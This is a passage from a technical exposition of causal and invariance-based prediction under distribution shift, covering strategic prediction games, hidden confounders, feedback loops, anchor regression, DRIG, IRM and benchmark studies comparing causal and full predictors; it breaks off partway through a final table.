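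Christiansen and colleagues prove that this problem has no solution without further assumptions. Suppose the true function can be any continuous function, and interventions can move the predictors into a region that the training data did not cover. Then for any prediction function and any number c, there is a model that fits the training distribution exactly but under which the prediction function's worst-case risk exceeds the best possible by at least c.

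If the function is linear, its values in the training range determine it everywhere. The same is true if it is smooth and continues in a straight line outside that range, as the NILE method assumes. A limit on the slope gives a weaker guarantee, which is useful only close to the training data. Two functions whose slopes never exceed K and that agree in the training range can differ by up to 2Kδ at a distance δ from it. When interventions leave X unrelated to any hidden causes of Y, the excess worst-case risk is therefore at most 4K²δ². In the example above, with K = 1 and δ = 2, this bound is 16, while the noise variance is 1.

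Manipulating a forbidden descendant cannot cause this problem for the stable blanket, because f_SB does not use the descendant and the descendant does not affect the variables in the blanket. Interventions on the permitted variables, such as a large shift in X1, can cause it. Training in several environments also helps here, because the relevant range is the one they cover together.

More recent methods extrapolate under other assumptions. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) assumes that the function behaves no more extremely outside the training range than inside it. This gives upper and lower bounds on the function, which coincide within the range and can differ outside it. *Progression* (2024) extrapolates the median of Y under assumptions about the tails of the distributions, and its main theorem includes a limit on how far one can reliably extrapolate.

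### When people react to the prediction

In the insurance example, the environment changes because customers respond to the insurer's prices. Kühne and colleagues model this as a prediction-intervention game. The insurer, called the leader, moves first and commits to a prediction function f. The follower, who stands for the customers, sees f or can query it, and then chooses the environment e that maximizes the follower's own utility V_e(f). The leader then has risk R_e(f). If several environments are equally good for the follower, the leader counts the worst of them, so the leader's problem is to choose f to minimize

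sup { R_e(f) : e maximizes V_e(f) }

The leader knows which variables the follower can change but may not know what the follower wants. One follower can represent many customers who each look at their own circumstances before acting. Kühne and colleagues show, under assumptions about what each customer can observe, that the average effect of their choices is the same as if one follower had set the equations for the whole population.

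The leader's risk cannot exceed the worst-case risk over all available environments, whatever the follower wants. The conditions for worst-case optimality are therefore useful here too, but the bound can be too pessimistic. In the example with the common shift, suppose δ = −1 and the follower can also replace X1 with independent noise. Replacing X1 would raise the risk of (X1 − X2)/3 from 0.67 to 1.33, but it would also raise the average prediction from 0 to 0.33, so a follower who wants a low average prediction would not do it. The leader's risk would therefore stay at 0.67, which is lower than the stable blanket's risk of 1.

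Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket is never worse for the leader than the parents of Y if the follower has either of these aims:

- **Harming the leader.** The follower maximizes the leader's risk.
- **Changing the average prediction.** The follower wants it to be higher, or lower, and subtracts any cost of the intervention. In symbols, V_e(f) = E_e[α + βf(X) − c_e(X)], where the cost c_e does not depend on f.

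The second aim fits the insurance customers, who want a low quote and have to pay for safety features or a new coat of paint. The proof uses the fact that, in every environment, the average prediction from an invariant set equals the average of Y. A follower therefore values any given environment the same whether the predictions use the parents or the stable blanket, and so makes the same choice. In the chosen environment, the stable blanket's risk is no higher than the parents'. Because the averages match, customers as a group can lower the average quote from either function only by lowering the average number of claims.

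*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) cites a related result by Horowitz and Rosenfeld. When a classifier uses only causes, people's reactions to it produce covariate shift. With other classifiers, there is also a shift from gaming, in which people change their features without changing the outcome.

When the follower has a different aim, the parents can predict better than the stable blanket. In an example from Kühne and colleagues, the follower sets X1 to 0 or 1. The probability that Y = 1 is 1/2 if X1 = 0 and 1/3 if X1 = 1. X2 is X1 times Y, so it equals Y when X1 = 1 and 0 when X1 = 0. The parents are {X1} and the stable blanket is {X1, X2}. The follower tries to minimize the average squared prediction.

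| Follower's choice | Average squared prediction, parents | Risk, parents | Average squared prediction, stable blanket | Risk, stable blanket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| X1 = 1 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0 |

The stable blanket is at least as good in both rows. But if the leader uses the parents, the follower chooses X1 = 1 and the leader's risk is 0.22. If the leader uses the stable blanket, the follower chooses X1 = 0 and the leader's risk is 0.25. The follower's aim is contrived, but the example shows that a function with a lower risk in every environment can lead to a worse outcome, because it changes what the follower does.

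Credit scoring in the United States is a real example of such a game. Some companies charge people $1,000 to $2,000 to become authorized users of a stranger's well-kept credit card account. The account's history improves their credit record but not their repayment habits. Kühne and colleagues cite an estimate that one added account moves 28% of subprime borrowers into a higher credit category. In 2007 the score developer FICO announced that its next model would ignore such accounts. After warnings that this might break a rule protecting spouses who share an account, FICO only reduced the accounts' weight. Ignoring them would have left overall accuracy statistically unchanged but made predictions significantly worse for applicants with at most two accounts of their own. Dropping a variable that people can manipulate may therefore make predictions worse for one group even when average accuracy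 barely changes.

### Simulated followers

The simulations by Kühne and colleagues described earlier were games of this kind, with a neural network as the follower. In the nonlinear version, giving the follower more freedom increased the errors of predictions from both the parents and the stable blanket, but for different reasons. For the parents, the whole increase came from estimation error.

For the stable blanket, about 80% of the increase came from the exact function. The follower lowered one parent for most cases, which moved Y to values where the unmanipulated child is less informative. In the equations, this child hardly responds to Y when Y is near −0.7.

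Giving the follower more information did not change the ranking of the three functions. In one variant, the change to the manipulated child could also depend on a parent and the unmanipulated child. In another, individual followers chose their own shifts, and the results were almost identical to those with a single follower for the whole population.

### A game in the light tunnel

Kühne and colleagues also played the game on a light tunnel like the one described earlier. Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann present the device in *The Causal Chambers* (2024). The response is whether an infrared reading at the first of three sensor positions exceeds a threshold. The seven predictors are the brightness of the red, green and blue light, and the infrared and visible readings at the other two positions.

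The interventions affect only the third position. They use a polarizer and a small infrared lamp whose settings can depend on Y. In one of the three training environments, neither setting depends on Y. In the other two, both settings are higher when Y = 1, by different amounts. As a result, the infrared reading at the third position predicts Y very well in training. Each training environment has 10,000 observations.

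The follower tried to make the average prediction as low as possible. It had 49 candidate interventions, some of which reverse the pattern so that the settings are higher when Y = 0. Kühne and colleagues limited the follower to the 1, 2, 5, 12 or 24 candidates closest to a reference setting. The follower judged each candidate on 500 observations, and Kühne and colleagues measured the leader's error on 500 others.

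They compared random forests on four fixed sets of variables with stabilized classification, which chose its set from the training data without using the graph. Stabilized classification selected five variables, the three colours and both readings at the second position. The follower could strongly influence the average prediction only for the forest that used all seven variables, and this forest had the largest error when there were many candidates. When the follower could choose from at least five candidates, stabilized classification and the forest that used the same five variables tied for the smallest error.

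The published information about the tunnel suggests a graph in which the stable blanket contains only the three colours. A forest that used only the colours was stable, but it was less accurate in the reference environment than the forests that also used readings from the second position. Tests on the training data indicated that the sensor readings are related even when the colours are known. Kühne and colleagues suspect a hidden common cause such as background lighting. Under a graph with such a cause, a construction by Xiang gives the same five variables that stabilized classification selected. This agreement is weaker evidence because the suspicion arose from the same training data.

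The game was also milder than a free choice among all 49 candidates would have been, because the follower could choose from at most 24. The other 25, which were never available, all reverse at least one of the settings, and more strongly than any reversal the follower could choose. The experiment therefore shows that the forest on all seven variables already fails under moderate manipulation, but it does not measure the forest's error under the strongest reversals.

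## Hidden causes, feedback and changes in the outcome's own mechanism

ICP and the stable blanket assume that Y shares no hidden cause with its predictors, is not part of a feedback loop and follows the same equation in every environment. When one of these assumptions fails, ICP often finds no invariant set and returns nothing. But it can also report an indirect cause of Y as a direct one, and a stable blanket derived from an incomplete graph can give predictions that change with the environment.

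### A hidden common cause of Y and its parent

Suppose a hidden variable H affects both Y and its only parent, P. Here and in the later examples, hidden variables and noises are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1.

P = H + eP, Y = P + H + eY

Regressing Y on P gives a slope of 1.5, although raising P by 1 raises Y by only 1, because H also tends to be high when P is high. If an environment shifts P by 2, Y rises by 2 but the prediction rises by 3, so the risk goes from 1.5 to 2.5. Including P opens the path E → P ← H → Y, because P is a collider on it. Leaving P out doesn't help, because the shift still reaches Y through P. No set is invariant, so with enough data ICP returns nothing and stabilized regression has no stable set to average over.

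Many hidden variables are harmless. A hidden cause of Y simply adds to the noise in Y if it is unrelated to the observed parents and no environment changes its distribution.

Peters and colleagues also give a weaker hypothesis that allows hidden common causes. It holds for a set S if there are coefficients γ, all zero outside S, for which Y − Xγ has the same distribution in every environment. Unlike H(S), it doesn't require Y − Xγ to be independent of the variables in S. In the example, Y − γP has mean 0 before the shift and 2(1 − γ) after it, so only γ = 1 works. The weaker hypothesis therefore holds for {P} but not for the empty set, and intersecting the accepted sets gives {P}. ICP's coverage guarantee still holds with this hypothesis, provided the environments don't change H or the equation for Y.

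This is closely related to instrumental variables. An instrument is a variable that affects the predictors but is related to Y only through them, and here the environment is the instrument. The usual instrumental estimate divides the change in the mean of Y by the change in the mean of P, which gives 2/2 = 1. The standard two-stage method needs the mean of P to change, and with a yes-or-no instrument it can handle only one predictor. A test of the weaker hypothesis can also use changes in variance. If an environment added noise of variance v to P, the variance of Y − γP would rise by (1 − γ)²v, so it would stay the same only if γ = 1.

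The weaker hypothesis gives ICP less power. In version B of the running example, the second environment raises Y by 2, X1 by 2, X2 by 5 and X3 by 2, without changing any variances. Y − X1, Y − 0.4X2 and Y − X3 keep the same distribution, so {X1}, {X2} and {X3} all pass. ICP would therefore return nothing, whereas it finds X1 under the original hypothesis.

The test is also slow, because ordinary regression no longer finds the right γ. Peters and colleagues suggest trying a grid of values, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of predictors. Ten predictors with ten values for each coefficient give ten billion combinations.

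### Causal Dantzig

*Causal Dantzig* (Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2019) avoids this search by assuming that environments only add shifts to the predictors, and that these shifts are uncorrelated with the noise and the hidden variables. If β is the vector of causal coefficients in a linear model, the average of X_j(Y − Xβ) is then the same in every environment for each predictor X_j. Least squares sets this average to zero, which does not recover the causal coefficients when a hidden variable affects both the predictors and Y.

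For two environments, the condition is a system of linear equations:

(G2 − G1)β = Z2 − Z1

G is the matrix of average products of the predictors with one another, and Z is the vector of their average products with Y. In the example with H, shifting P by 2 raises the average of P² from 2 to 6 and the average of PY from 3 to 7. Both rise by 4, so the estimate is 4/4 = 1, the correct causal coefficient. With many predictors, a regularized version picks the coefficients with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that nearly solve the equations.

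The environments have to shift the predictors in enough different ways to determine β. In version B, the three equations are all multiples of 2β1 + 5β2 + 2β3 = 2, so they have infinitely many solutions. Independent random shifts of all three predictors would give the unique solution (1, 0, 0), even though X2 and X3 are effects of Y.

Unlike ICP, causal Dantzig usually returns an estimate even when its assumptions fail. If an experiment set P to 3 instead of adding a shift, P would no longer depend on H, and the estimate would be 0.86. A user who checked the variance of P would notice the problem, because it would drop from 2 to 0, which an added shift cannot cause. If the environment shifted H by 2 and left the equation for P unchanged, the estimate would be 2, and the data would look exactly as if the environment had shifted P and the causal coefficient were 2.

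### When ICP reports an indirect cause

Hidden variables can also lead ICP to a wrong answer. Suppose P has an observed cause, Q:

Q = eQ, P = Q + H + eP, Y = P + H + eY

If the environment shifts Q, {P} is not invariant, because including P opens the path E → Q → P ← H → Y. Including Q blocks this path, so {Q} and {Q, P} are both invariant. ICP returns their intersection, {Q}, which contains an indirect cause of Y but not its parent. Peters and colleagues give an example with the same pattern of accepted sets.

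If the distribution is faithful to a graph without cycles and the test makes no errors, ICP's output provably contains only ancestors of Y, even with hidden variables. This is because an invariant set stays invariant when the non-ancestors of Y are removed, which is also the reasoning behind ancestry search. If no set is invariant, the output is empty.

This result requires a test of the whole conditional distribution. It doesn't cover sampling error or the error of treating a curved relation as linear, which led ICP to select an effect of Y in an earlier example.

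### Changes in the equation for Y

If an environment changes the equation for Y, the graph has an arrow E → Y. No variable lies on that path, so no set of predictors can block it. Under faithfulness, no set is invariant, and with enough data ICP returns nothing.

In a small sample, ICP can still return effects of Y. Suppose an environment changes only the equation for Y in the running example, to Y = X1 + 3 + eY. The intercept changes by 3 in the regression on {X1}, but by only 0.6 in the regression on {X2, X3}, because X2 and X3 both rise with Y. With 50 observations per environment, Method II would accept {X2, X3} in about half of samples. If it also rejected every set lacking X2 or X3, as it often would, ICP would report both effects as causes.

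The shift also reverses the usual ranking of the predictions. The risk becomes 10 for the parent-based prediction, 2.75 for the stable blanket and 1.33 for the three-variable rule. Effects of Y help here because they change with Y.

Peters and colleagues modify invariant causal prediction to handle cases where at most V environments change the equation for Y, even if nobody knows which ones. The procedure accepts a set S if S passes the invariance test on some group of environments that leaves out at most V of them. The parents of Y satisfy this weaker hypothesis, so the guarantee still holds. The procedure needs no correction for the number of groups, because it rejects S only if the test rejects S on every group.

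With ten environments and V = 2, there are 45 groups of eight to test for each set. A bigger drawback than the extra computation is that ICP finds fewer causes. With two environments and V = 1, each group can consist of a single environment, so every set passes and the output is empty. ICP rejects a set only if the data show a violation whichever V environments are left out. An informative experiment that appears in only one environment therefore can't help reject a set, even if that environment never changed the equation for Y.

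### Stable blankets with hidden variables

Xiang extends the stable blanket to graphs with hidden variables by removing the hidden variables and recording their effects on the remaining ones. A directed path through hidden variables becomes a single arrow, and a hidden common cause of two observed variables becomes a two-headed edge between them. Y's district consists of Y and every variable connected to it by a chain of two-headed edges.

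In the example with Q and P, the new graph is Q → P → Y with an added edge P ↔ Y. The usual stable-blanket rule ignores this edge and selects only {P}. If Q shifts by 3, the risk of predicting from P alone rises from 1.67 to 2.67. Xiang's construction also includes the parents of Y's district, so it selects {P, Q}, even though Q has no direct link to Y. The best prediction from this set is 1.5P − 0.5Q, which has a risk of 1.5 however far Q shifts.

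Xiang assumes that no environment changes a variable in Y's district, because if one did, there might be no stable set. The example where the environment directly shifts P violates this assumption, and no set is invariant there. But the assumption isn't always necessary. If P had no effect on Y and the two were related only through H, the empty set would be invariant.

Even when the assumption holds, there can be several stable sets and no rule for choosing between them from the graph alone. Here is an example with a hidden variable H, in which the environment shifts B by s:

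Y = eY, A = Y + H + eA, B = H + s + eB, C = Y + B + eC

A and B share the hidden cause H, so the graph contains the path E → B ↔ A ← Y. Both are colliders on this path, so a stable set can leave out either one and its descendants.

- Leaving out B also removes C, which is an effect of B. The stable set is then {A}, and the best prediction is A/3, with a risk of 0.67.
- Leaving out A keeps B and C. The best prediction is (C − B)/2, with a risk of 0.5.

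Using all three variables would lower the risk to 0.375 when there is no shift, but the prediction would depend on s. Which of the two stable sets is better depends on the noise. If eC had variance 4 instead of 1, the risk of using {B, C} would be 0.8, and {A} would be better. Xiang suggests leaving out the collider farthest from Y, because this can keep more variables. In this example, this rule would leave out B and keep only A.

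Stabilized regression uses data to compare the accuracy of stable sets, so it could choose between {A} and {B, C} without knowing the graph. It can also find extra variables like Q, as it may have done in the light-tunnel experiment.

### Feedback loops

The linear form of ICP allows some feedback among the predictors, but not a loop that includes Y. Suppose P and Y affect each other, Q affects P, and the environment shifts Q:

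Q = eQ, P = 0.5Y + Q + eP, Y = 0.5P + eY

Although P is the only parent of Y, {P} is not invariant, because P also depends on the noise in Y. Regressing Y on P gives a slope of 2/3. If Q shifts by 3, P rises by 4 and Y by 2, but the prediction rises by 2.67. The invariant sets are {Q} and {Q, P}, so ICP again returns Q, an indirect cause.

Xiang treats each feedback loop as a unit, defined as a maximal group of variables in which each one affects every other, directly or indirectly. Y's Markov blanket contains the other variables in Y's loop, the parents of that loop, the loops containing Y's children, and the parents of those loops. In the example, P is in Y's loop and Q is the loop's parent, so the stable blanket is {P, Q}. The best prediction is 0.8P − 0.4Q, and its risk is 0.8 under any shift in Q.

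If Y affects a feedback loop that doesn't contain Y, and an environment changes any variable in that loop, a stable set has to leave out the whole loop and everything it affects. For example, if Y causes C, C and D affect each other, and the environment changes only D, a stable set has to leave out both C and D. Xiang assumes that no environment changes a variable in Y's own loop.

The weaker hypothesis of Peters and colleagues can help if an environment changes the feedback loop containing Y. In this example, if the environment shifted P directly, Y − 0.5P would still equal eY and have the same distribution.

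### When the hidden cause itself shifts

The weaker hypothesis and causal Dantzig both require the distribution of the hidden variables to stay the same. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue that this distribution often changes, and that these changes explain why adding non-causal variables can improve predictions in new environments.

The example with H and P shows how this can happen. Suppose we also observe W = H + eW, a proxy for H that is neither a cause nor an effect of Y. The table gives the risk of three prediction functions, two of which are regressions fitted to data without shifts.

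| Prediction | No shift | H shifts by 3 | P shifts by 3 | W shifts by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal effect of P only: P | 2 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Regression on P: 1.5P | 1.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 1.5 |
| Regression on P and W: (4P + W)/3 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

The causal coefficient does best when P shifts but far worse than the others when H shifts. Adding W reduces the damage from a shift in H because W contains information about H. More proxies would reduce the damage further, but a noisy proxy can't eliminate it. Using W also adds a risk, because W's own equation may change.

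Reddy and colleagues develop their argument with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. They split the information that a prediction Ŷ contains about Y into several parts. In terms of the predictors X, their result is:

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(X; Y | E) + ½[I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | X)] + ½[I(X; E) − I(X; E | Y)] − I(X; Y | Ŷ)

The first term is the information that X provides about Y within environments, and the last is the part of X's information about Y that the prediction does not use. This equation is correct. Their main theorem states that if a hidden variable affects both X and Y, and either X causes Y or Y causes X, the two brackets cancel. They conclude that a model should learn the relation within each environment instead of a single invariant relation.

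The theorem is false in general. According to the proof, the graph implies that one bracket is at least zero and the other at most zero. But the two brackets are always equal, so this can hold only when both are zero. In the example with H and P, suppose H has very different means in two equally likely environments. P provides 1 bit of information about Y within each environment. Either P or Y is also enough to identify a case's environment, which adds another bit. The total is close to 2 bits, whereas the theorem gives 1.

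Methods that learn relations within environments also need a way to predict in a new one. Reddy and colleagues suggest describing each environment by summary statistics of X, such as its mean. In their simulation, Y rises with X within every environment but falls with X in the pooled data, and a regression that includes these statistics recovers the positive relation within environments. Adding a proxy for the hidden variable improves the predictions further.

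This approach requires a batch of cases from the new environment, and it can fail if the shift there has a different cause from the shifts in training. In the example with H and P, the best prediction is 1.5P + 0.5m if H caused the shift and 1.5P − 0.5m if the environment shifted P directly, where m is the mean of P in the new environment. A model trained on shifts in H would therefore correct in the wrong direction for a direct shift in P.

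The paper also states that adding informative non-causal variables increases the information about Y within environments and reduces I(Y; E | X), the dependence of Y on the environment once X is known. The first part follows from the definition of an informative variable. The proof of the second relies on the claim that conditioning usually reduces mutual information, so I(Y; E | X) tends to fall but is not guaranteed to.

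Reddy and colleagues tested their ideas on eight tabular datasets, including food stamps, hospital readmission and income. They found that the distributions of X, Y, X given Y and Y given X changed in all eight, and took this as evidence of shifts in hidden common causes. But all four distributions also change in version B of the running example, which has no hidden variable. In addition, the estimate of I(Y; E | X) is about 2 for seven of the datasets, which is impossible because it cannot exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no outcome.

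The accuracy results don't depend on these estimates. The table shows average percentage accuracy in new environments for three nested groups of predictors taken from an earlier benchmark.

| Method | Clearly causal | Also arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO, which minimizes the largest risk | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
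| IRM, which seeks one classifier that is best in every environment | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREX, which penalizes differences in risk | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

For four of the five methods, most of the improvement comes from adding the arguably causal variables, and three methods do slightly worse when the remaining variables are added. The gain may therefore come mainly from causes of Y that the strictest group leaves out, which could explain it without a hidden common cause.

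The methods designed for new environments did worse than ordinary training, but these averages come from five random settings per method. After tuning on five of the datasets, the neural network reached 80.9%, Group DRO 79.6% and IRM 65.5%. The experiments did not test ICP or stabilized regression.

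## Shifts of limited strength and tests on real data

The stable blanket leaves out every intervened child of Y, even one whose equation barely changes. If the child's shift is bounded, giving the child a small weight is better than leaving it out.

### The best linear rule for a bounded shift

Suppose that in version A of the running example the squared shift s² never exceeds C. A linear rule aX1 + bX2 + cX3 then has the error

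(1 − a − b − c)X1 + (1 − b − c)eY − b(s + e2) − c·e3

The noises are independent with variance 1, so the risk is

(1 − a − b − c)² + (1 − b − c)² + c² + (1 + s²)b²

This is largest at s² = C. Choosing a = 1 − b − c makes the first term zero and leaves a² + c² + (1 + C)b², where the three weights add up to 1. This sum is smallest when X2 has weight 1/(3 + 2C) and X1 and X3 each have weight (1 + C)/(3 + 2C), which is also the worst-case risk. In effect, X1, X2 and X3 are three measurements of Y, and the rule weights X2 as if its error variance were 1 + C instead of 1. An intercept would not help, because the shift can go in either direction.

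| Bound C on s² | Weight of X2 | Risk without a shift | Worst-case risk | Beats the stable blanket for shifts below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.22 |
| 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 2.12 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 3.08 |
| 25 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 7.18 |
| no limit | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |

Exact invariance raises the worst-case risk by 1/(6 + 4C) compared with the best rule for a given C. The increase is 0.17 when nothing shifts (C = 0), 0.08 at C = 1.5 and 0.01 at C = 25.

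The bound C doesn't have to be accurate. A rule designed for C has a lower risk than the stable blanket as long as s² is below 1.5 + 2C, so it still does better when the squared shift is twice the bound. But it does badly when the shift is much larger. At s = 10, the rule for C = 1.5 has a risk of 3.15, whereas being too cautious never adds more than 0.17 to the risk here.

### Anchor regression

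In practice nobody knows the equations or which variables will shift. Anchor regression, from Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, learns the directions of the shifts from the training data and leaves only their strength to the user. An anchor A is an observed variable that no other variable in the model affects, such as the environment label. The method chooses the coefficients b that minimize

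E[((I − P_A)(Y − Xb))²] + γ E[(P_A(Y − Xb))²]

where P_A(Z) is the best linear prediction of Z from A. If A is the environment label, P_A of the residual is the mean residual in each environment. The first term is then the variance of the residuals within environments, and the second is γ times the average squared mean residual. At γ = 1 the two add up to the ordinary squared error. Larger values add a penalty, γ − 1 times the second term, for predictions that are too high in some environments and too low in others.

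To compute the estimate, one multiplies the differences between the environment means of X and Y and their overall means by √γ, leaves each observation's deviation from its environment mean unchanged, and runs least squares on the resulting data.

The guarantee applies to a linear structural causal model in which the anchors add shifts MA to the variables. The matrix M contains the effect of each anchor on each variable. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the objective equals the largest risk over all shifts v with

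vvᵀ ⪯ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ

where ⪯ means that the right side minus the left is positive semidefinite. The proof uses the fact that the residual is a linear function wᵀ(ε + v) of the noises ε and the shift. The noises contribute the same amount to the risk under every shift, and the shift contributes (wᵀv)². The largest value of this square within the limit is γ times the average squared mean residual in training. Minimizing the objective therefore minimizes the worst-case risk over shifts in the directions seen in training, up to √γ times as strong.

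In version A, anchor regression gives exactly the rule derived above, with C equal to γ times the variance of the training shifts. With equal amounts of data at s = 0 and s = 3, the shifts have a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 2.25. Protecting against s = 10 requires a γ of about 32, which reduces the weight of X2 from 0.13 in the pooled regression to 0.007. As γ grows without limit, the solution approaches the stable-blanket prediction (X1 + X3)/2.

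In version B it doesn't, because the training environments shift in only one direction, by 2 in X1 together with 3 in X2. In the limit, anchor regression gives the same rule as NegDRO, 0.23X1 + 0.13X2 + 0.43X3, which fails when X2 shifts alone.

An example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues shows that even the true causal coefficient can be too cautious. A is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and H is hidden:

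X = A + H + eX, Y = X + 2H + eY

If a new environment shifts X by t, the prediction bX has risk (3 − b)² + (1 − b)²(1 + t²) + 1.

| Method | Coefficient b | Risk at t = 0 | Risk at t = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression within environments (γ = 0) | 2 | 3 | 6.24 |
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 |
| Anchor regression with γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.29 |
| Causal coefficient (γ → ∞) | 1 | 5 | 5 |

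The causal coefficient has the lowest risk of the four only for shifts larger than about 3.5. If the new environment shifts H instead of X, the causal coefficient has the highest risk at every shift strength.

In anchor regression, the anchors may also affect Y or hidden variables directly, which ICP and the stable blanket do not allow. When they do, increasing γ no longer recovers causal effects, but the method's guarantee still holds for further shifts in the same directions.

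### Shifts in variance

Anchor regression responds only to changes in means. Suppose the second training environment adds noise of variance 2 to X2 without changing its mean. The mean residual in each environment is then zero, so the penalty is zero for any γ. The method therefore returns the pooled regression, which gives X2 a weight of 0.2.

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, extend the approach to such changes with a method called DRIG. It minimizes

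R_0 + γ Σ_e w_e (R_e − R_0)

where R_e is the risk in environment e, R_0 is the lowest of these risks, and the weights w_e add up to one. At γ = 0 this is least squares on a reference environment, and at γ = 1 it is least squares on the pooled data. With two environments, it approaches causal Dantzig as γ grows.

The guarantee assumes a linear model and a reference environment whose noises are no larger than those in any other environment, in the matrix sense used above. If S_e is the matrix of average products of the noises in environment e, including any shifts, DRIG has the lowest worst-case risk of all linear rules over new environments whose noise v satisfies

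E[vvᵀ] ⪯ S_0 + γ Σ_e w_e (S_e − S_0)

In the example with extra noise in X2 and equal amounts of data, DRIG with γ = 10 gives X2 a weight of 0.04. If a new environment adds noise of variance 10, DRIG's risk is 0.48, compared with 0.76 for anchor regression. The two methods agree when environments change only means. With two environments, anchor regression protects against shifts in at most two dimensions, while DRIG can protect against shifts in every direction if the second environment disturbs all the variables.

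The right γ depends on how strong future shifts will be, so neither method can learn it from the training environments alone. In the simulations by Pfister and colleagues where anchor regression failed, the right γ was about 100, and cross-validation across the training environments could not have found it.

*Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (Sola, Bühlmann and Shen, 2025) extends guarantees for shifts of limited strength to nonlinear models. According to the paper, such guarantees existed only for linear models until recently. *Causality and Distribution Shift* (Thams, 2022) includes a linear method that is worst-case optimal for bounded shifts in the mean of a hidden common cause, if the data include proxies for that cause.

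### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, replaces the subset of variables with a learned representation, such as the output of a neural network. It looks for a representation on which the same final prediction function is best in every environment. This suits images, where no single pixel causes the label. But the version used in practice checks only that rescaling the prediction f would not lower the risk in any environment. For squared error this means E_e[f(X)(Y − f(X))] = 0. This gives one equation per environment, so there are many solutions when there are only a few environments. In version B without an intercept, the solution with the lowest risk is 0.24X1 + 0.08X2 + 0.57X3. Its risk is 0.47 in both training environments, slightly lower than the stable blanket's, but rises to 1.05 if X2 alone shifts by 10. Rosenfeld,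 Ravikumar and Risteski proved in 2020 that, in a linear model, IRM can rely on unstable features unless there are more environments than such features. Kamath and colleagues showed in 2021 that the practical penalty can accept a predictor that is not invariant, even with unlimited data. On benchmarks, methods of this kind have not consistently beaten ordinary training, as Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*. They attribute this to theory that assumes many or very diverse training environments.

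### Causal and full predictors on 16 tasks

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), by Nastl and Hardt, reports the largest direct test of causal predictors on real shifts. They trained 42,000 models on 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks, including income, food stamps, voting, diabetes and hospital mortality. Each dataset has natural environments, such as groups defined by race in the diabetes data.

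Nastl and Hardt sorted the variables using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. They labelled a variable causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. The wider "arguably causal" group also includes variables that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may affect them too. For diabetes, the causal variables are education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity, diet and exercise are only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can change them. High blood pressure and heart disease count as effects.

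| Task | All variables | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood lead | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Hospital readmission | 46 | 42 | 5 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Length of stay in intensive care | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

For each group of variables, they tuned many kinds of model and selected them by accuracy in the training environments. Within the error bars, the models with all variables had the highest accuracy in all 16 tasks, both in the training environments and in the new one. The models with the arguably causal variables came second. In seven tasks, the models with only causal variables did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

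The causal models also failed to show their expected advantage in stability. Their accuracy often fell further in the new environment than that of the full models, and the difference was significant in seven tasks. Their accuracy fell less in only one task, hospital mortality, where they were predicting the majority outcome. Comparing drops in accuracy is less informative than comparing accuracy itself, because a model that always predicts the majority outcome has an accuracy equal to that outcome's share, so its drop measures only how much the share changed.

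In five tasks, some variables were clearly effects of the outcome. On their own, these variables predicted no better than a constant in the training environments, and in two of the tasks they predicted extremely badly in the new environment. Even so, adding them to the causal variables improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks.

Methods designed to find invariant relations did not help either. Eight tasks had enough training environments to run IRM and similar methods, and none of these methods beat an ordinary model on the arguably causal variables. Nastl and Hardt report ICP results for six tasks, and ICP returned variables in only one of them.

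None of this tests the stable blanket directly, because the blanket can contain effects of Y that the causal groups exclude. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) gives a constructed example of the difference. A classifier that uses an unstable variable is almost perfect in both training environments but wrong half the time in a new one. A classifier that uses only the direct causes is wrong 20% of the time in every environment. A third, which uses only a stable effect of Y, has a small error in every environment, so comparing only the first two would miss the best option.

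Nastl and Hardt come closest to testing stable sets when they compare 500 random subsets of the variables in each task with the full set. Only a few subsets, all in one task, did significantly better. The childhood lead task has seven variables and therefore only 128 subsets. Five hundred draws can cover nearly all of them, so a stable set with a clear advantage would probably have shown up. The voting task has 54 variables and about 18 quadrillion subsets, so we can learn very little from the check there.

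The exception was predicting whether pupils answer a question correctly. All the subsets that did better left out the skill being tested, such as rounding, even though it clearly affects whether the answer is right. Nastl and Hardt don't have an explanation. The pupils in the new environment may have been good at different skills. The skill being tested would then still be a cause, but its relation to the outcome would have changed.

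### Three explanations for the full model's success

A full model can predict new data better than a causal one for at least three reasons, all of which can occur in the running example. In every row below, the full model is the regression on all measured variables, fitted at baseline.

| Explanation | Change to the example | Risk of the supposed causal model | Risk of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
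| Weak shifts | X2 shifts by 0.5 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Wrongly labelled causes | X3 is labelled as the only cause, and X1 shifts by 3 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
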